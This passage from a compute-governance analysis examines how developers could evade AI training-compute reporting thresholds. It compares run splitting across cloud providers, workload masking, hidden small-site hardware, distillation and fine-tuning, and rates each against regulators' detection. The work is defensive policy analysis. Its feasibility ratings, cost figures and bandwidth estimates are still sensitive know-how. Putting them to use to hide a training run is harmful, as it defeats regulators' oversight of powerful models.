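Analysts draw different conclusions about how these methods affect structuring. Seferis and Fist think the remaining traffic would still reveal a split run. Kryś and colleagues, in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, think the methods make parallel splitting much more feasible. A 2025 analysis by the AI policy news site Transformer, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, quotes the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who think fears about tracking such training are overstated because so few companies own enough chips.

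Seferis and Fist are right that copies still exchange a large amount of data. Even at one exchange every 500 steps, each copy in the 400-billion-parameter example sends 1.6 petabytes, 2,000 times the size of the model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, also calls DiLoCo's exchanges "bandwidth-heavy" and proposes a way to reduce the time copies spend waiting for them.

But they allowed for a roughly thousandfold reduction, and the Covenant-72B training run has exceeded that. Its participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed each update 146-fold. Together these cut each participant's uploads by a factor of about 4,400, compared with sending the full update at four bytes per parameter after every step. Downloads fell by less, because each participant had to fetch everyone else's updates.

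If the same reduction worked for the 400-billion-parameter model, each copy would send about 365 terabytes over the whole run. Seferis and Fist's procedure treats two parallel jobs as connected above a data limit, D, which the earlier example set at 800 terabytes. A regulator would have to set D considerably lower to catch such a run. Nobody has tested this much compression on a model that large, and it might damage quality more than it did at 72 billion parameters.

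A lower limit would include more honest customers. The text of a 15-trillion-token training set is 60 terabytes at about four bytes per token, and a company that copies it to a few sites already moves a comparable amount of data. Companies that train on images or video move far more.

Honest developers will probably also link their sites more often to get around local power limits. Transformer reports an industry analyst's estimate that Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a group of sites using 10 gigawatts in total, which could perform 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days, roughly 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

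European policy may encourage the same practice. The RAND report *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) recommends that the EU survey its cross-border fibre and simplify its rules so that separate data centres can train models together. If the EU follows this advice, its regulators will see more legitimate training traffic between sites just as they begin to enforce the AI Act's threshold. A regulator could ask developers to declare such arrangements in advance, so that undeclared traffic stands out.

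Seferis and Fist add that each piece of a split frontier run would itself be a significant fraction of a frontier run. This argument is strong for the largest models. If a run of 5 × 10^26 operations were split among ten providers, each would host a job of 5 × 10^25 operations, and any provider would notice a customer that large regardless of its network traffic. The argument is weaker for a run just above the Californian threshold, where each of ten pieces would use about 10^25 operations.

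### Whether splitting is practical

Transformer argues that only about a dozen companies own enough computing capacity for frontier training, even counting capacity spread over many sites. It adds that small data centres are still expensive and that governments can track large chip purchases. It also argues that a developer would have to connect its sites with huge amounts of fibre, which requires construction that is easy to see.

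Later work has weakened the argument about fibre the most. It still holds for ordinary training, which needs 740 gigabits per second in the 400-billion-parameter example. But Google's 12-billion-parameter run needed no new cables, and Covenant's participants used the public internet. Both models were much smaller than frontier models, but Charles and colleagues' simulation suggests that existing connections might also be enough for a 405-billion-parameter model if the developer accepts some idle time.

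The argument about ownership applies to a developer that builds its own sites and wants to reach the frontier. An evader can rent chips instead, and a run at the threshold needs far fewer of them than a frontier run. On renters, Transformer points out that cloud companies know who uses large amounts of compute, and suggests that a government programme for sharing this information could catch customers who split their training among several companies. The other two analyses also rely on such sharing, so all three disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kryś and colleagues are more worried mainly because they think work on customer checks and monitoring is too slow.

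Transformer's strongest argument is that the developer still has to pay for all the computation, even though low-communication training reduces the data that sites exchange. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele make the same point about Europe, where distributed training could combine existing chips but would not add any.

Splitting a run also takes somewhat more computation to reach the same quality. Epoch AI estimates from Charles and colleagues' results that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need about 1.5 times as much. For a run that would otherwise cost $140 million, this adds $70 million. With four copies and the 6% penalty at 10 billion parameters, the extra cost would be about $8 million. Both figures are well above the $2 million that the ordinary firm in the earlier example saved by not reporting, so such a firm would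 lose money by splitting its run. Neither cost would deter an actor that cannot get the compute legally and values the model highly.

The extra computation also makes a split run slightly easier to find if providers pool their records, since the customer's total rises from 10^26 to as much as 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Without pooled records, the increase helps the regulator much less, because the customer can divide it among the same providers.

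Rahman (2026) concludes from modelling that a well-funded developer that owns hardware spread over many sites could exceed every existing threshold without any one site being large enough to attract monitoring. This conclusion extrapolates far beyond any tested scale, since the Californian threshold is about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

Reinforcement learning may make all these estimates out of date. Most machines in this stage of training generate answers, and only some update the model's parameters. Those generating answers occasionally need a fresh copy of the parameters and send back mainly text, so they exchange much less data than machines in data-parallel training do. Epoch AI describes one example, INTELLECT-2, in which Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way. The machines that generated answers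 used about four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

California's law counts compute used for reinforcement learning, but a provider that measured only the answer-generating machines would see activity much like inference. Transformer says its reassuring conclusion might not last, mainly because reinforcement learning is growing. The researcher Ege Erdil told the site the effect is highly uncertain because researchers understand reinforcement learning less well than pre-training.

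## Which evasion strategies count as serious under which assumptions

An evasion strategy can be technically possible and still matter little, because a provider would notice it or because the evader has an easier way to get what it wants. A strategy is serious if it passes four tests:

1. The evader has the money, chips and skills to carry it out.
2. More likely than not, nobody notices before the model is finished.
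3. It serves the evader better than its alternatives, which include filing the report, waiting for costs to fall, renting openly abroad, and using some other strategy.
4. The resulting model is one that the rule was meant to bring to the regulator's attention.

The third test rules out most ordinary firms, because they rarely gain from evasion. It can also rule out actors with a strong motive if they can get compute without evasion. For example, the Chinese companies in the Carnegie Endowment's account could rent restricted chips openly abroad.

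The fourth test reflects Pistillo and colleagues' point that a threshold is not an end in itself. An evader who secretly exceeds 10^26 operations using an inefficient method may end up with a weaker model than a competitor who lawfully used a fifth as many operations and did not have to report them.

### Four strategies under four sets of assumptions

The ratings below are for an evader with several hundred million dollars and a strong reason to hide a run just above 10^26 operations. It wants to finish the run within 18 months. In the first three columns, the evader is a cloud customer with no large data centre of its own. Where providers pool their records, identity checks connect all its accounts. In the last column, the evader owns the machines or has a provider's help.

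A strategy is rated "serious" if it passes all four tests, "moderate" if at least one result is in doubt, and "minor" if it clearly fails one. The ratings are this reference's own inference from the evidence on visibility, pooling, trust and cost, and no study has tested them.

| Strategy | Honest providers, pooled records | Honest providers, no pooling | Pooled records, coarse measurements only | Untrusted provider or owner |
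|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential splitting | Minor | Serious | Minor | Minor |
| Parallel splitting | Minor | Moderate | Minor | Minor |
| Masking | Moderate | Minor | Serious | Moderate |
| Undeclared hardware | Moderate | Minor | Minor | Serious |

When honest providers pool detailed records, sequential splitting fails because the customer's total compute is the same however many jobs it is split into. Parallel splitting fails for the same reason, as long as the regulator adds up all of a customer's training jobs and not only those that exchange a lot of data. Masking is a moderate concern. Rahman and Tajdari's program had a detection rate of at least 90% for 15 of the 20 families of disguise they tested, but it did much worse against evaders who knew how it worked. Undeclared hardware is also a moderate concern, because 5,300 H100s with servers and networking would cost about $270 million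 at Rahman's prices, roughly twice the cost of renting, and large purchases leave traces.

If cloud providers do not pool information, sequential splitting is a serious threat because an evader needs only two providers and barely has to change the training. Parallel splitting is a moderate threat because it needs extra computation and nobody has demonstrated it at this scale. Masking and undeclared hardware are minor threats because splitting costs less than either.

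If providers pool their records but have only bills, power readings and traffic volumes, both kinds of splitting remain minor, because the bills are enough to calculate a customer's total compute. Masking becomes serious because the regulator knows that the customer used enough compute for a large training run but has trouble distinguishing that run from the operation of a popular chatbot. An evader that already operates a chatbot can use it as an explanation. Undeclared hardware is minor because disguising a job on rented machines costs less.

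If the provider or owner is untrusted, the evader has no reason to use either kind of splitting, because it can run the whole job in one place unseen. Masking matters only if a regulator demands readings from the machines, and the evader can then forge them. Undeclared hardware is serious because no honest outsider keeps records of what the machines do.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Relative to the first column, the loss of pooling changes the ranking most. The ratings for the two kinds of splitting rise, and those for the other two strategies fall because the evader no longer needs them. Identity checks that fail to connect the evader's accounts have the same effect.

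Losing detailed measurements changes two ratings and losing trust changes only one, but that count understates how much distrust weakens the regulator's position. A legislature can fix a lack of pooling by ordering providers to report each customer's total to one office, but sharing records more widely doesn't correct false ones.

If providers do not pool records, a limit on speed would make parallel splitting more dangerous than sequential splitting. Suppose each provider investigates every customer with more than about 1,100 H100s, the limit in Seferis and Fist's procedure. A sequential splitter who stayed below this limit would need about seven years to perform 10^26 operations. A parallel splitter could finish in 18 months with fewer than ten unconnected accounts, even if splitting raised the compute needed by half.

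How serious a strategy is also depends on the size of the run. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that, without pooling, a run of 10^27 operations may need more providers than an evader can find, so sequential splitting drops from serious to moderate. A run at the European threshold costs about $14 million and needs only about 530 H100s for 18 months, so many more actors pass the first test.

An evader that can wait needs fewer chips at once, but it also has less reason to evade, because it can wait until better algorithms bring an equally capable model below the threshold.

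### Detection as a game

The ratings treat the regulator's behaviour as fixed, but in practice the regulator and the evader respond to each other. Moon and colleagues at RAND studied this in a June 2025 game-theoretic report. In such a game, one player wants to train a model unnoticed and chooses how to arrange the work. The other player sees only what a provider can observe and has to decide whether training is taking place.

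Moon and colleagues found that duties based only on FLOP may leave training undetected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes their example, the open language model BLOOM, whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. In theory, a developer could have hidden the training by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. A rule based only on the size of individual jobs would have had to cover very small jobs to catch it.

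Training BLOOM used less than a hundredth of California's compute threshold, and about 160 H100s could repeat it in 105 days. An evader who split a run of 10^26 operations into jobs of 10^22 would have 10,000 jobs and would still need thousands of chips to finish in a reasonable time. The example is therefore stronger evidence against a very low per-job threshold than against the thresholds now in force.

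The RAND report also considers signals other than FLOP, such as the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. AI relies heavily on these operations, so a high share suggests an AI job. But inference uses them as much as training does, and a provider often cannot read the counters that record them.

Power use is another signal. BLOOM's training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out in a large data centre. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would be much harder to overlook because its 29,000 H100s, at 700 watts each, would draw about 20 megawatts.

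Moon and colleagues recommend combining compute measurements with identity checks, which do not depend on a compute threshold. This combination would help against the 58 jobs only if someone could then link them to one customer.

A simpler textbook model, the inspection game, shows why the cost of inspections matters so much. A developer that would profit from evasion if nobody checked chooses whether to evade. A regulator chooses whether to inspect, at a cost c. If the developer evades and the regulator does not inspect, the public suffers a harm h. Inspecting is worthwhile for the regulator only if the probability q that the developer is evading exceeds c/h. If q were higher than that, the regulator would always inspect, and evasion would stop paying. If q were lower, it would never inspect, and the developer would evade freely. The two sides therefore settle at

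q = c/h.

If an inspection costs $1 million and a missed run does $100 million of harm, one such developer in a hundred evades. Halving the cost of an inspection halves that share. Larger fines do not change the share, because the regulator responds by inspecting less often. The model assumes that every inspection is accurate and that both sides know all the numbers, which no regulator of AI can yet expect. It still gives a reason to spend money on making inspections cheaper before making penalties tougher.

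### Hardware in many small sites

An evader with its own data centre does not currently need to hide its machines in small groups, but it would if a government introduced a register of clusters. The strictest proposal, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

Rahman modelled an evader who keeps every site just within that limit, connects the sites over ordinary internet links of 100 megabits per second, and trains for up to two years. The model compares the result with training in a single data centre:

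Q = C × η × χ

C is the computation that the chips perform for training. The factor η, between 0 and 1, accounts for losses from spreading the work over many sites, such as copies of the model drifting apart. The factor χ accounts for the loss from training a model that is too small for the amount of computation it receives, which the evader has to do because small sites have little memory. Q is the computation that a developer with one data centre would need to train an equally good model.

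| Target, after losses from spreading the work (C × η) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent training in one data centre (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At 10^25 operations the strategy looks practical for a company, since 34 sites are few enough to run discreetly. At 10^26 it fails at least two of the four tests. Very few evaders could pay $3.8 billion or keep 4,706 sites secret, and any who managed it would get a model that a normal developer could train with about a fifth of the operations.

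The figures for the largest run are also the least certain. Rahman fitted the formulas to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated them to as many as 250 times that number. The analysis also assumes that the evader has tens of trillions of tokens of fresh training text, more than anyone is known to have collected from the open web.

Watching internet traffic would probably not reveal these sites. Rahman calculates that each site in the 10^25 case needs less than 40 megabits per second, while an average American household connection downloads at 310 and uploads at 57. Limiting every connection to 10 megabits per second would raise the evader's cost from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but it would severely slow everyone else's internet. Rahman has more confidence in tracking chips and rewarding whistleblowers, and in basing registration on a cluster's memory as well as its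 speed, since each site needs a lot of memory to hold the model.

In GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, Heim and Egan warn that an owner short of chips could also rent cloud capacity for many small, ordinary tasks to free its own machines for training. The rented work would match the customer's description, so a workload classifier would have no grounds to flag it, and the training run would never appear in a provider's records.

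### Routes that need no large hidden run

An evader can get a capable model without a large training run. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several techniques that produce similar abilities with less training compute. Developers routinely use most of these techniques for reasons unrelated to regulation.

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains another model on its answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes cases in which developers did this without permission. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that these exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens.

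Producing those answers takes little compute relative to the reporting thresholds. If the copied model had 400 billion parameters, generating 400 billion tokens would take about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, or 3% of the European threshold, and would run on the other company's machines. Training on the answers could reduce the copier's own compute by much more than that. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for up to about a tenfold reduction, though in one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher. On those figures, a copier could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using between 10^25 and 4 × 10^25.

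Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers gained from copying. CNAS points out that a proper test would require training the same large model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An article in Just Security cites a more cautious judgement from the Brookings Institution that large-scale copying may partly explain how Chinese developers get close to the American frontier with far less compute.

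A developer that copa stronger model's outputs still has to train or obtain a basic model first, because even 400 billion tokens are less than 3% of a 15-trillion-token training set. It also needs a stronger model to copy. A developer that secretly trains its own large model and releases only a smaller copy gains nothing under the Californian or European rules, and still has to hide the large run.

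The campaigns that CNAS describes do resemble structuring in one respect, which is that they split activity across accounts and companies. One network operated more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and customers spread their questions over several companies that host the same model, so each company saw only some of them. These are the identity and pooling problems again, and the campaigns suggest that some developers already have experience managing many false accounts.

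**Adapting an open model.** Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that adding 14.4% to a model's training compute lowers its prediction error by about 2%, the smallest improvement they could reliably distinguish from chance. In 2025 they recommended that the United States count fine-tuning that uses more than 15% of the original compute. The European guidelines set the threshold at a third. By the same formula, adding a third lowers the error by about 4%, so a company can noticeably improve an open model in Europe without taking on a developer's duties.

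Some misuse needs hardly any training. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that people can cheaply remove the safety training from an open model, and treat this as a failure case for their whole approach. If an open model already has a dangerous ability, detecting hidden training runs doesn't prevent anyone from accessing it.

Developers can also enlarge a small model and continue training it, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

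**Using more compute per answer.** A model often does better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can typically replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. A developer could then train a model with 10^24 operations that matches, on some tasks, one trained with 10^26.

Moving compute from training to inference works better the fewer answers the developer needs. A 1,000-token answer from a model with 40 billion parameters takes 8 × 10^13 operations, or 8 × 10^16 if the developer spends a thousand times as much compute on it. The operations saved in training would cover about 1.2 billion answers at the higher figure. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but a group that needs a million answers for one project would still save nearly all of those operations,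 and none of its inference would count toward a training threshold.

These routes make structuring a lesser concern for an actor that wants an ability somebody else already has. Copying, adapting and waiting are all cheaper than a hidden run of 10^26 operations, so structuring fails the third test. These routes help much less if the actor wants to go beyond existing models, or to develop a new model without its competitors or a regulator knowing. Structuring remains a real option for that actor, and the same techniques can shrink the run it has to hide.

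They also need different remedies. Pooled cloud records would not stop someone from copying a model through its public interface. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting reused models at more than their actual compute, to offset the compute saved by reusing them. Sytsma's advice to protect the other inputs an actor needs to cause harm also applies.

### The costs of misjudging the evader

If a regulator underestimates evaders, its monitoring gives false assurance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that false assurance can also delay work on stronger methods. The mistake is hard to notice because the monitoring reports look the same whether there are no hidden runs or the system misses them all.

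The draft treaty with the 16-chip limit, for example, was meant to keep unregistered clusters from training a dangerous model together, using rules that ordinary people would never break by accident. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that the drafters settled on a connection speed of 25 gigabits per second, which is slower than the links in AI data centres. Low-communication training needs far less. The sites in Rahman's 10^25 case use less than a six-hundredth of that speed. The treaty would still have forbidden such a network, but if inspectors found a site, the evader could deny that it was part of one.

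Early workload classifiers did well on jobs that nobody had tried to disguise, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed customers who add noise to their computing or split it among accounts as an unsolved problem. The lowest detection rate in Rahman and Tajdari's tests was 43%. If that rate held for whole training runs, a regulator that expected to catch nearly all of them would miss more than half.

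The drawbacks of assuming too strong an evader are easier to see. The world's 16 million H100-equivalents could make about 6,000 clusters of 2,600 chips, or a million clusters of 16. A cluster of 16 costs around $800,000, which a university laboratory or a medium-sized company can afford. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research by Puri, which found that thresholds low enough to block attacks with very small models would disrupt much legitimate academic and business work. More intrusive monitoring also runs into the constitutional limits that *Compute Monitoring* describes.

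Strict monitoring can also push evaders elsewhere. If every cloud provider pools detailed records, a determined evader's best remaining strategies are masking and using its own hardware, and a regulator sees much less of what happens on that hardware. Yoon and colleagues found a related effect in a game-theoretic model of export controls, where very strict controls backfired by speeding up the rival country's own chip development.

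An analyst who assumes the evader has unlimited money and skill may also conclude that no rule can work. Mueller argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all computing infrastructure. This argument is strong against a rule that must stop every hidden run, but a reporting rule can be worth having if it reliably covers companies that rent tens of thousands of chips, even though a hostile state could evade it.

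How strict the reporting limit should be depends on how much harm a missed run would do. Suppose a lower limit covers 1,000 more customers, checking each one costs $50,000, and the checks raise the chance of catching a hidden run by ten percentage points. The checks cost $50 million in total, so they are worthwhile only if missing the run would do more than $500 million of harm. A late transparency report does far less damage than that, but a secretly trained model that could help someone attack a power grid might do far more. A limit that is too strict for a law meant mainly to get documents published can therefore be too weak for one meant to prevent a catastrophe.

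Regulators could test how capable evaders are by paying a team to train a model across several providers and seeing whether anyone noticed. The providers' management would know about the test, but the staff who watch for evasion would not. Repeating a run the size of BLOOM would cost about $800,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The test would show whether providers connect accounts and keep the records that detection depends on, but not how well someone could hide a run a hundred times larger.
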